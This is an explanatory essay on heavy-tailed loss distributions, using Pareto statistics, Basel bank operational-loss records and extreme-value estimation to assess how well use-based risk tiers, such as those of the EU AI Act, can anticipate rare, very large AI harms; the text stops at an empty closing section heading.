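# Heavy-tailed harm from AI deployment and what it implies for risk-tiered regulation

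## What does it mean for harm to be heavy-tailed?

Harm is heavy-tailed when very large events are common enough that a few of them can make up much of the total. Losses from earthquakes, nuclear accidents and cyber attacks follow this pattern. Road deaths mostly do not, since a year's toll comes from many crashes that each kill one or two people. Artificial intelligence (AI) now causes some harm in hospitals, banks and shops, but its record is too short to show clearly which pattern that harm follows.

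Heavy tails matter for the European Union's AI Act because the duties it places on a system depend largely on what people use the system for. This approach works best when regulators can identify the most harmful uses in advance, and heavy tails make that harder. Explaining why takes a little probability theory, most of which insurers and bank supervisors used long before AI harm became a concern.

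### Frequency and severity

Total harm over a year depends on the number of loss events (frequency) and the size of each one (severity). Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, writes the total as Z = X₁ + … + X_N, where N is the number of events and each X is the size of one. If the number of events is independent of their sizes, the expected total is the expected number times the expected size.

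Very different risks can have the same expected cost. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers a year a wrong answer that costs each of them $100, while a control system at a factory fails once in ten years and does $1 million of damage. Both cost $100,000 a year on average. The chatbot's errors show up in the accounts within weeks, but the control system can easily run for nine years without failing.

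Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the largest losses from single incidents seem to be rising. Their examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a Minnesota solar company blames false statements in Google's AI search for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. The lead author works at a company that underwrites AI risk, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident data are too noisy and cover too few years for strong conclusions.

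### The Pareto law and the tail index

Some quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman points out that the tallest person on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. The average is therefore a good guide to one person's height but a poor guide to one town's population.

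The standard model for quantities like town size is the Pareto law, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who proposed it for incomes in the 1890s. For losses of at least 1 it reads:

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The left side is the chance that a loss X exceeds the size x. The unit is arbitrary, so 1 could stand for $10,000 if that is the smallest loss anyone bothers to write down. The number α is the tail index, and it says how fast the chance of a larger loss falls. Each time the size doubles, the chance of exceeding it drops to an eighth if α is 3, and only to a half if α is 1. The lower the tail index, the heavier the tail. (Some authors give the same information as the shape parameter, ξ = 1/α.)

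If the sizes of harmful events follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index α above 1, the largest 1% of events account for a share 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all harm. This follows from formulas in *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019). One event in a hundred exceeds the size 0.01^(−1/α), and the events above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Since the smallest loss is 1, the average of all events is also α/(α − 1). The share of the top 1% is 0.01 times their average, divided by the overall average, so the factor α/(α − 1) cancels.

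| Tail index α | Chance of a loss above 100 | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of all harm in the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 250 | 1.8 | 6 | 46% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2 | infinite | tends to 100% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | 2.4 | infinite | tends to 100% |

In the row for α = 1.2, with a floor of $10,000, half of all events cost less than about $18,000, but the mean is $60,000, and 88% of events fall below it. The most expensive 1% of events, those costing more than $464,000, account for nearly half of all the harm. Even a careful study of the typical event would therefore give the wrong idea of the average.

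As the tail gets heavier, the median in the table rises only from 1.3 to 2.4, while the mean rises from 1.5 to infinity. We can therefore learn almost nothing from ordinary events about how bad the rare ones are.

Power outages are a real example. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) used six years of records from one utility in the north-eastern United States and grouped line outages that overlapped in time into events. Among the 558 events with ten or more outages, the tail index was 1.3, and the largest event had 1,540 outages.

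Many lopsided quantities do not follow a Pareto law. One common alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In a lognormal with the same median and mean as the Pareto law at α = 1.2, the top 1% of events hold 22% of the harm instead of 46%. The gap is wider for extreme losses. A loss above 10,000 has a chance of 1 in 63,000 under the Pareto law and about 1 in 66 million under the lognormal. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) shows that a lognormal behaves almost like a bell curve when its spread is small and much like a power law when its spread is large. The mean of a lognormal is always finite, however large the spread.

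An exponential distribution, the usual border between thin and heavy tails, with the same mean of 6 gives a loss above 100 a chance of about 1 in 17 million, against 1 in 250 under the Pareto law. The top 1% of events under the exponential hold about 6% of the total, slightly more than under a Pareto law with α = 3. So a modest top-1% share does not prove that a tail is thin, because the difference may appear only in events much rarer than one in a hundred.

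### When the mean is infinite

A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or below has no finite mean. The reason is easiest to see at exactly 1. If we sort losses into bands from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, each band holds half as many events as the one below it, but the events are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean. Because there is no last band, the sum grows without limit. At a tail index of 1.2, each band adds about 13% less than the one before, so the mean is finite, but much of it comes from bands so high that few people will ever see an event in them.

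Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but that average never settles as the list grows. The largest of n losses is typically around n^(1/α). At α = 0.8, that is about 316 for a hundred events, 100,000 for ten thousand and 32 million for a million. Divided by the number of events, this one loss adds roughly 3, then 10, then 32 to the average, so collecting more data tends to push the average up. Newman notes that if someone collected many such samples, the average would often be fairly small and occasionally enormous.

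Even when the mean is finite, estimating it reliably can take a very large sample. Taleb calculated how many observations are needed for the average to be as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. A Pareto law with α = 3 requires 543. The 80/20 pattern, in which a fifth of the cases hold four fifths of the total and α is a little above 1.1, requires more than a billion. Under the 80/20 pattern, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 92% of observations lie below the true mean, so a small sample will usually understate it.

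The largest loss grows with the number of events, which also matters for the AI cases that Trout and colleagues describe. By their index, incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. At α = 1.2, that increase would make the largest loss about three times as large even if incidents were no more severe in general. The claim for tens of millions is far more than three times the disputed refund, but two notable cases are too few to show whether the tail has thickened.

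An obvious objection to infinite-mean models is that the world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept this but argue that such models still fit many loss records better than finite-mean ones do. The estimates of α they collect range from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, and from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. However, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can be certain a real data set came from an infinite-mean distribution.

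*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) shows that a ceiling on losses makes the true mean finite. Until a loss comes close to the ceiling, however, the data look the same as they would without one, and the sample average stays nearly useless. The true mean also depends heavily on the ceiling. If α is 0.8 and any loss above a million counts as exactly a million, the mean is about 75. Raising the ceiling to a billion raises the mean to about 312, while the median stays at 2.4. An analyst who wants the average harm must therefore know the size of the worst possible event, which usually nobody has observed.

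### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Because averages are so unreliable here, banks and insurers measure the tail directly. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019), a short guide to international bank rules, covers the two usual measures. Value at risk is the loss that a firm will exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases that exceed it. The Committee moved its rules for trading losses from value at risk to expected shortfall because value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are.

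For a single event under the Pareto law, the 99% value at risk is the size that one event in a hundred exceeds. The expected shortfall is the average size of the events that exceed it, and equals α/(α − 1) times the value at risk. At α = 3, the value at risk is 4.6 times the minimum event size and the expected shortfall is 7 times. At α = 1.2, they are 46 and 279 times, so a firm that held reserves only up to its value at risk would face losses averaging six times its reserves whenever a loss exceeded them.

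When α is 1 or below, value at risk is still finite (316 at α = 0.8), but expected shortfall is infinite. Losses above any threshold follow a Pareto law with the same tail index, so their average is infinite, like the overall average. Value at risk has a different problem. Insurance relies on the idea that pooling independent risks makes them safer, but Chen and Wang show that pooling independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean raises the value at risk. For two such losses at α = 0.8, the value at risk of the pair, far out in the tail, is about 19% higher than the sum of the two separate figures. At α = 1.2 it is about 11% lower.

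These measures need a loss distribution, which is a further difficulty for AI systems. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, allows value at risk and expected shortfall only where a defensible distribution exists, and otherwise calls for stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. It looks beyond the average because a severe outcome can remain possible even when expected loss is small.

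### Sorting AI systems by use

A risk tier is a legal class of AI systems with its own set of duties. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a system for one of the uses the law lists counts as high-risk and has to meet requirements that don't apply to most other systems. Sorting systems by use in this way assumes that lawmakers can tell in advance which uses will cause most of the harm.

Sorting AI systems by use makes sense if the same system can carry different levels of risk in different settings, which is the starting point of *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk. But *CENTRY* also defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which is hard to estimate from past incidents when harm is heavy-tailed. Suppose a regulator has records of 50 past incidents for some use, and their severity follows a Pareto law with α = 1.2. There is about a 60% chance that the records include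 none of the largest 1% of events, which account for nearly half the harm. In that case, the use would look safer than it is.

It is not yet clear whether AI harm is heavy-tailed. Trout and colleagues say that losses from AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the worst cases. Sorting systems by risk may still be useful if they do, since lawmakers can consider what a system is able to damage as well as what it has damaged so far. Ahmad and Dobson's grid data suggest that categories can be informative if they are ranked by the right measure. When they split the 558 large events by cause, the tail index was about 1.0 for trees, 2.5 for miscellaneous causes and 0.5 for weather, where a lower index means a heavier tail. The weather figure is rough because it rests on only 29 events. Weather was also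 the smallest group, so ranking the causes by number of events would have put the heaviest tail last.

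## What do bank losses show about where harm concentrates?

In the power grid, the cause with the fewest events had the heaviest tail. Bank loss records allow a much larger test of whether the frequent problems are also the costly ones. For about two decades, large banks have recorded their losses from fraud, errors, lawsuits and breakdowns in a shared set of categories.

### The Basel categories

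The categories come from Basel II, a set of international bank rules that regulators finalised in 2006. Basel II required banks to hold capital against operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or outside events rather than bad loans or market moves. It also let some banks calculate the required capital from their own loss records, which gave them a good reason to keep those records carefully. Later rules dropped this option.

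Each loss is classified by what went wrong, using seven event types, and by the activity involved, using eight business lines such as retail banking and corporate finance. The figures below are from the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), for which 119 banks submitted 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, mostly from 2002 to 2007. The table covers losses of €20,000 or more, because banks recorded smaller ones less consistently.

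| Event type | Example | Share of losses | Share of money lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, delivery and process management | A payment to the wrong account | 31% | 25% | €244,000 |
| External fraud | A forged cheque | 26% | 8% | €91,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | The sale of an unsuitable investment | 18% | 52% | €866,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A discrimination claim | 18% | 6% | €102,000 |
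| Internal fraud | A trader who hides unauthorised trades | 4% | 6% | €437,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | A power cut that stops payments | 2% | 1% | €184,000 |
| Damage to physical assets | A fire at an office | 1% | 1% | €350,000 |

The costliest type of loss is "clients, products and business practices". *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) gives as examples aggressive sales, privacy breaches, misuse of confidential information and the mis-selling of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. "Misconduct" is a convenient short name for this type, although it also includes honest negligence and badly designed products. Misconduct accounted for fewer than one in five losses but more than half of the money lost, while external fraud accounted for a quarter of the losses and 8% of the money.

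The contrast is sharper when losses are sorted by both event type and business line. External fraud in retail banking produced about 7,300 losses a year, which was 22% of all losses but 6% of the money lost. Misconduct in corporate finance, the business of raising money for companies and advising them on deals, produced about 100 losses a year. These were 0.3% of all losses but 26% of the money lost. The costliest of the 56 combinations ranked 23rd by frequency.

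### A few dozen very large losses

Losses are spread even more unevenly by size than by type. The next table includes the small losses and shows amounts before subtracting any money the banks recovered.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Share of losses | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20,000 | 9,897,083 | 98.5% | 19% |
| €20,000 to €100,000 | 121,533 | 1.2% | 8% |
| €100,000 to €1 million | 30,598 | 0.3% | 13% |
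| €1 million to €10 million | 3,208 | 0.03% | 14% |
| €10 million to €100 million | 333 | 0.003% | 13% |
| €100 million or more | 41 | 0.0004% | 34% |

Only 41 of the ten million losses accounted for a third of the total amount lost. The 374 losses of €10 million or more accounted for 47%, yet at least half of the banks had no loss of that size. The pattern became visible only when the banks pooled their data, because a typical bank's own records, even if complete, could include none of these large losses.

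At one very large international bank, one event accounted for more than half of the money lost to external fraud and another for more than half of the money lost to misconduct, while losses from process errors were spread much more evenly. Chen and Cosslett (2021), in *Semi-Nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events*, studied the bank's losses of $10,000 or more from 2008 to early 2017. These three event types made up more than 96% of the total amount lost. The loss from Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme was 309 times the average of the 423 external frauds, or about 73% of their total. A fine over money-laundering controls was 171 times the average of the 324 misconduct losses, or about 53% of their total. The largest of the 746 process errors made up about 7% of the total for that type.

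The concentration of bank losses by type gives only weak support to regulation by category. Three of the seven types account for 96% of the money lost, but they also account for most losses by number (75% in the 2008 exercise), so knowing the type does little to narrow the search for large losses. Most of the external fraud total came from one event, which would have been hard to predict from the other 422 frauds.

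The ranking of loss types can also depend on how a bank files a single loss. The bank that Chen and Cosslett studied filed its loss from Madoff, an outsider who committed fraud, under external fraud. In 2002, North American banks lost heavily to accounting fraud at several corporate clients, and they filed those losses under misconduct. Either choice is defensible, but filing the Madoff loss under misconduct would have cut the bank's external fraud total by almost three quarters.

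### Did one crisis create the pattern?

The very large settlements banks paid after the 2008 financial crisis can't fully explain why misconduct looks dominant, because misconduct also dominates in the 2008 exercise, whose data end in March 2008 at the latest. But that result owed a lot to an earlier episode. Losses of €20,000 or more totalled €12.1 billion in 2002 and €7.9 billion in 2007, even though the banks recorded only 10,216 of them in 2002 and 36,622 in 2007. The Basel Committee attributes the 2002 total to a few large losses from the accounting frauds.

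Banks recorded those losses as misconduct in corporate finance. Without that combination, misconduct's share of the money lost falls from 52% to 36%, and the share from process errors rises from 25% to 34%. At the median bank, process errors already cost more than misconduct. The most expensive type of loss also varied by region. Process errors cost the most in Australia and Japan. Employment claims cost the most in the combined group of Brazil and India, because of labour lawsuits in Brazil.

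Other data sets make it possible to compare periods. The Basel Committee's *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk* (2002) covers 27,371 losses at 30 banks from 1998 to 2000, and a second exercise covers 89 banks in 2001. Aldasoro and colleagues used more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks from 2002 to 2017, drawn from the records of ORX, an association through which banks share anonymised loss data. ORX's *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* gives figures for 2023.

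| Data | Years | Most frequent type | Costliest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 30 banks | 1998–2000 | Process errors (42%) | Process errors (35%) |
| Basel Committee, 89 banks | 2001 | External fraud (44%) | Process errors (30%) |
| Basel Committee, 119 banks | Mostly 2002–2007 | Process errors (31%) | Misconduct (52%) |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 74 banks | 2002–2017 | Process errors | Misconduct |
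| ORX members | 2023 | External fraud (56%) | Process errors (about half) |

The thresholds and the banks differ from row to row, so small differences mean little, but the costliest type clearly changes. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost in 2001, almost as much as process errors, because of the September 11 attacks. In the 2008 exercise it made up 1%.

The distribution of losses across business lines changed even more. Corporate finance accounted for 2% of the money lost in the 2001 data and 28% in the 2008 exercise, while commercial banking fell from 35% to 8%. Business lines are banking's closest equivalent to categories of AI use. A regulator who had set the strictest rules for the lines with the largest losses in 2001 would have regulated corporate finance lightly, one year before the accounting frauds produced some of the largest losses in the data.

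Some features persisted. In the 1998–2000 data, the 284 losses above €1 million made up about 1% of losses by number and nearly three quarters by value. Process errors accounted for at least a quarter of the money lost in each of the three Basel exercises. It therefore seems safer to predict that a few events will account for most of the money lost than to predict which category they will come from.

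### Why misconduct losses arrive late

Aldasoro and colleagues divided each year's losses by the income of the banks that reported them, because ORX gained members over time. Losses rose sharply after the financial crisis and fell strongly from 2015. Misconduct at large banks explains most of the rise, which appears in the amount of money lost but not in the number of losses.

The losses also took years to reach the banks' accounts. They peak in 2009 if dated by when banks discovered them, and in 2011 if dated by when banks recorded them. Misconduct losses took an average of 827 days from the event to the accounts, compared with 199 days for external fraud and 139 for technology failures. On average, banks took 566 days to discover misconduct, perhaps because nothing visibly stops working, and 77 days to discover a technology failure. Recording a misconduct loss after discovery took another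 261 days, and legal proceedings often lengthen this stage.

Losses were higher one to two years after credit booms, presumably because banks had been less careful during the booms. Regions with stronger bank supervision had fewer losses relative to income, but Aldasoro and colleagues found no clear effect on the average size of a loss. Having fewer losses should still make the largest one smaller, but the result gives little reason to think that ordinary good supervision makes the tail of the loss distribution thinner.

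ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports that member banks lost €13.8 billion to operational risk in 2024, down from an average of €23.8 billion a year over the previous five years, mainly because misconduct and process errors cost less. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) reports that total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years. ORX suggests that better risk management and digital processes may have helped.

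That may be right, but a run of years without a huge loss is also normal when losses are heavy-tailed. External fraud cost ORX's members €6.8 billion in 2020 and averaged €2.9 billion a year in the other five years from 2019 to 2024. Large settlements also continue. TD Bank tops the 2024 loss table in Risk.net's *Operational risk data* series, in the year of its American money-laundering settlement. The financial sector had fewer publicly reported losses in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, but ORX counted almost twice as many above $100 million.

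### System failures and cyber attacks

If AI risk is treated as technology risk, the closest type of bank loss is "business disruption and system failures", which made up 0.8% of the money lost in the 1998–2000 data and 1.2% in the 2008 exercise. It has become more costly since, and ORX reports that the severity of technology failures nearly tripled in 2025. If the type's share were still only about 1%, a tripling would bring it to about 3%.

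Incident counts give a very different impression. European authorities recorded 3,383 incidents at financial firms in 2025, and half of them began with a system failure or malfunction, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. Outages are easy to notice and report but usually end when engineers fix them, whereas mis-selling can continue for years while everything seems to work.

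The low figure for system failures excludes harm from software that runs as designed, because this type covers only hardware, software, telecoms or power that stops working. If a program runs as designed and recommends an unsuitable loan to 100,000 customers, the bank would probably record the resulting claims as misconduct, which includes product design. Many plausible AI harms at a bank would therefore count as misconduct, the type that has produced the largest losses.

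Cyber attacks have no event type of their own, so Aldasoro and colleagues estimated their cost from narrower subcategories, such as damage from hacking and technology failures. Their narrow definition gives almost 14,000 losses, about 2% of the sample. A wider definition must overstate the true figure, because it also includes rogue trading and ordinary theft. Even so, cyber losses were a small part of total operational losses, apart from a jump around 2016. Most losses under the narrow definition came from technology failures, and damage from hacking seems to have been low.

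However, cyber losses may account for up to a third of banks' total operational value at risk, defined here as the annual loss exceeded only once in a thousand years. A category can cost little in most years and still add a lot to losses in the worst ones. The estimate relies on a rough definition of cyber losses and a fitted distribution, so it is much less certain than the totals. A later version of the study, *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), reports that the cyber share of value at risk is growing.

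Banks may also be unusually well protected. *The drivers of cyber risk*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, examined a separate set of more than 100,000 cyber incidents across the economy. It found that financial firms suffer more attacks than other firms but have lower average costs because they spend more on security. Costs were higher when one incident hit several organisations at once.

Money lost so far is therefore a better guide to harm than the number of events, but it can still understate a category whose worst year has not happened yet. The Basel Committee similarly warned in 2002 that the loss types with the most events, or the most money lost, were not necessarily the riskiest, because risk also depends on how much losses vary around their average.

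### What carries over to AI

The most useful thing for AI regulators to copy from banks is probably their shared set of categories. Banks classify each loss by what went wrong and by the activity involved, and neither would be enough alone. Corporate finance accounted for less than 1% of losses by number but 28% by value, and 94% of that value came from misconduct. If regulators classified AI harm only by use, they would not record what went wrong. Agreeing on categories could take a while, though. Banks are still working out where AI fits in their operational risk frameworks, according to Osborn (2026) in *Op Risk Benchmarking*.

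The case for reporting thresholds also carries over to AI. In the 2008 exercise, losses of €20,000 or more were only 1.6% of the losses that banks submitted but 90% of the money lost after recoveries, so a threshold of that size would have spared banks 98% of the reports and still captured most of the money. A threshold for AI would need some way to compare a financial loss with an injury or a wrongful arrest, which banks rarely have to do.

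AI developers and the companies that use their systems can also expect legal claims that take years to settle. If harm from AI took as long to reach the accounts as bank misconduct does, the cost of an event in December 2026 would appear in about March 2029. The most recent years in any record of AI harm will therefore look safer than they were. Aldasoro and colleagues left out data after 2017 for this reason, because banks had not yet discovered or recorded some of the later losses.

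The biggest difference between bank losses and AI harm is who bears them. A bank records the money it loses, and the typical bank in the 2008 exercise recovered only about 3% of it from insurers. Harm to customers enters the record when a court or regulator makes the bank pay for it, so misconduct losses measure enforcement as well as harm. If regulators had been more lenient after the financial crisis, customers would have suffered just as much, but the banks' recorded losses would have been smaller and less heavy-tailed. Much of the harm from AI falls on people outside the company that built or used the system, such as victims of voice-cloning fraud. Unless those people can win compensation, that harm will not appear in any company's accounts.

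Banks also had to keep records. In the EU, for example, they report the number and amount of their new losses to supervisors by event type and business line. Banks share data through ORX voluntarily, but they rely on records they would need to keep anyway. Even so, the shared database took time to build. After five years it had 36 members and 63,554 losses, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, and it now has about 1.3 million losses totalling €674 billion. Most AI incident databases started without such records and rely on press reports.

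## How well can the size of rare losses be estimated from past ones?

Banks have recorded more than a million operational losses, but estimating how large the next very large one could be still requires extrapolating beyond the losses on record. The standard method is peaks over threshold, which comes from the statistics of extreme events. Banks are a useful test of such extrapolation because regulators once let some of them use models of this kind to set their own capital.

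### Peaks over threshold

The method uses only the largest losses, since thousands of small card frauds reveal little about a billion-dollar fine. An analyst picks a threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the other losses exceed it. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) = (1 + y/(αβ))^(−α)

The left side is the chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds it by more than y. α is the tail index, as before, and β sets the typical size of the excess. If β equals u/α, the curve is exactly the Pareto law with a minimum of u.

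A theorem from the 1970s justifies this choice. As the threshold rises, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution for essentially all continuous distributions in common use (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016, *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*). An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the whole distribution. But the theorem gives no general rule for how high the threshold has to be.

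If the Pareto law holds above the threshold, the simplest way to estimate α is the Hill estimator:

α = k / [ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)]

Here k is the number of losses above the threshold and each X is the size of one. Suppose five losses are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 times the threshold. Their natural logarithms average 1.13, so the estimate is 1/1.13, or 0.88, which implies an infinite mean. Without the largest loss, the estimate is 1.5, which implies a finite mean.

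The last step is the extrapolation. If k of the n recorded losses exceeded u, the size that a future loss exceeds with probability p is:

x = u + αβ × [(k/(np))^(1/α) − 1]

Under the Pareto law this simplifies to u × (k/(np))^(1/α). Because α is in the exponent, a small error in estimating α causes a large error in the estimated loss when p is much smaller than k/n.

### What fifty losses can show

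Suppose an analyst has 50 losses above $1 million, and the Hill estimate of the tail index α is 1.2. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses. Here it is 1.2/√50, or 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 1.53. The true mean could be infinite, because the interval includes values of α below 1.

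| Tail index α | Size that 1 in 1,000 of these losses exceed | Size that 1 in 10,000 exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | $90 million | $410 million |
| 1.2 | $320 million | $2.2 billion |
| 0.87 | $2.8 billion | $40 billion |

If the 50 losses came from five years of records, they happened ten times a year on average, so the middle column shows the once-in-a-century loss and the last column the once-in-a-thousand-years loss. The data are consistent with a once-in-a-century loss of $90 million and with one 30 times as large.

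Halving the standard error would take four times as many losses. With an estimate of 1.2, it would take about 140 losses above the threshold for the interval to exclude an infinite mean. The example also understates the uncertainty because it assumes an exact Pareto law. Fitting the generalised Pareto distribution instead requires estimating β as well, which raises the standard error of α to about 0.37.

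*Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, by Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann, summarises a simulation study of how much data the method needs. The researchers drew samples of losses from known distributions, estimated a rare loss from each sample, and compared the estimate with the true value. The table shows how many losses they needed for an accurate estimate when they set the threshold so that 10% of losses exceeded it.

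| Distribution of losses | To estimate the 1-in-100 loss | To estimate the 1-in-1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 250 | 250 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Embrechts and colleagues call this a best case, because the simulated losses were independent and came from a distribution that never changed. Real operational losses tend to cluster, and they shift with the business cycle and regulation. Some have no useful precedent. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after one trader's hidden bets, and Embrechts and colleagues doubt that any capital requirement would have saved it.

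### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves more losses to work with, but some may not belong to the tail, while a high threshold leaves too few. The next table shows how much this matters, using the results the Hill method would typically give for 1,000 losses from the lognormal distribution compared earlier with the Pareto law at α = 1.2. That lognormal had a median of 1.8 and a mean of 6. The correct answer for the last column is about 590.

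| Losses used | Estimate of α | 95% interval | Estimated 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 300 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 11,000 |
| Largest 100 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 2,100 |
| Largest 10 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 | 760 |

Using the largest 300 losses gives the narrowest interval but the worst estimate, almost 20 times too high. It also suggests that the mean could be infinite, although a lognormal always has a finite mean. Using the largest 10 comes closest on average, but the interval is so wide that the estimate from any single sample could be far off. The standard error measures only the uncertainty from having few losses, not the error from using the wrong curve.

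Analysts plot the estimate of α against the number of losses used and look for a stretch where it stays roughly flat. This works in Chen and Wang's example of the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the plot flattens once the threshold reaches about the top 5% of costs and gives an estimate of about 0.85. A similar plot for AT&T's share price has no flat stretch. Another common check, plotting the average excess above each threshold, fails when the mean is infinite.

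Even when one threshold clearly fits best, there may be too few events above it. In the power-grid data, the Pareto law fitted best for events with at least 16 to 20 line outages, but Ahmad and Dobson set the threshold at 10 to have enough events to compare causes and seasons. They also show why it helps to work with logarithms, as the Hill estimator does. Measuring the grid's resilience with a 10% standard error takes about 200 large events, or two years of data for this utility, if the index uses the logarithm of each event's size. It takes about 1,090 events, or almost twelve years of data, if the index uses the size itself.

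### When nothing has happened yet

Sometimes no past loss exceeds the threshold. If a catastrophe has probability p each year and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 26%. Four years, about the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT, rule out only those above about 53%. Ruling out probabilities above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

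Pooling data from many users can shorten the wait for evidence about rare losses. If 300 hospitals each use an AI system for a year without a disaster, the annual probability of a disaster at each hospital is probably below 1%. But this holds only if the hospitals would fail independently. If they all run the same model, one flaw could affect them all, and the year of data is closer to a single observation than to 300.

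### Are bank losses really infinite on average?

In *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), Moscadelli, an economist at the Bank of Italy, applied peaks over threshold to more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had submitted to the Basel Committee. Moscadelli reported that the method described the largest losses well in each of the eight business lines. The estimates of α ranged from about 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

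Chen and Wang report that only two of the six estimates below 1 were significantly so, while Cirillo and Taleb count three: corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. The thinnest tail was in asset management, where α was about 1.2, based on 107 losses above the threshold. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 2.0, so even there the mean may not be finite.

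Corporate finance had cost banks little in these data, but its heavy estimated tail was a useful warning of the much larger losses that came with the accounting frauds. Commercial banking had the heaviest estimated tail of all, yet its share of the money lost later fell sharply. Because a tail index measures what could happen, it can take decades to find out whether an estimate was right.

*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) questions how banks could use loss models with infinite means. It warns that pooling risks can increase risk when means are infinite, and that a single loss can use up all of a bank's capital, which it calls the "one loss causes ruin" problem. If even one business line has an infinite mean loss, so does the bank as a whole.

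Cirillo and Taleb reply that no bank can lose more than it is worth. They kept Moscadelli's estimates but capped losses at €100 billion, roughly the value of a large international bank. For corporate finance, the 99% value at risk barely changed, and the expected shortfall became finite, at about 20 times the value at risk. Halving the cap lowered the expected shortfall by only 13%. They tested the approach on 1,000 simulated losses with α = 0.8 and a known cap. The ordinary average was about 60% of the true mean, while their estimate was within 1% of it.

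This works well for a bank estimating its own risk, because the bank knows its own value, but less well for harm to other people. Cirillo and Taleb leave out losses that spread from the bank to the rest of the financial system, and an AI developer's market value does not limit the harm its systems can do to outsiders.

### Gaps in the records

A minimum size for reporting does not by itself bias the estimate of the tail index α, as long as the analyst's threshold is above that minimum. If the tail follows a generalised Pareto distribution, raising the threshold changes the scale β but not α. The estimate becomes biased when larger losses are more likely to be recorded, as they probably are in databases built from press reports. Suppose a database records 10% of losses at the threshold and all losses 100,000 times as large, with the proportion rising by the same factor for each tenfold increase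 in size. If the true α is 1.2, the estimate from these records will be about 1.0.

Pooling several firms' records provides more large losses but assumes that all the firms face the same loss distribution. Torresetti and Nordio, in *Scaling operational loss data and its systemic risk implications*, warn that a bank can distort its capital if it uses other banks' losses without adjusting for scale. But the adjustment is not simple. Moscadelli (2014), in *Discussion on the paper "Evidence, Estimates and Extreme Values from Austria"*, reports that in a study of more than 42,000 Austrian losses, the average loss was only weakly related to bank size among banks that were not too different in size.

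Exposure also changes. If the use of an AI system doubles every year and serious incidents grow in proportion, a five-year record of 50 incidents will have about 26 in its last year, and about 52 will follow in the next. An analyst who assumed the five-year average of 10 a year would expect only about a fifth of that number. At α = 1.2, the analyst would underestimate the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded next year by a factor of about four. Dividing incidents by use would fix this if good figures for use existed and the systems stayed the same.

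### When banks set their own capital

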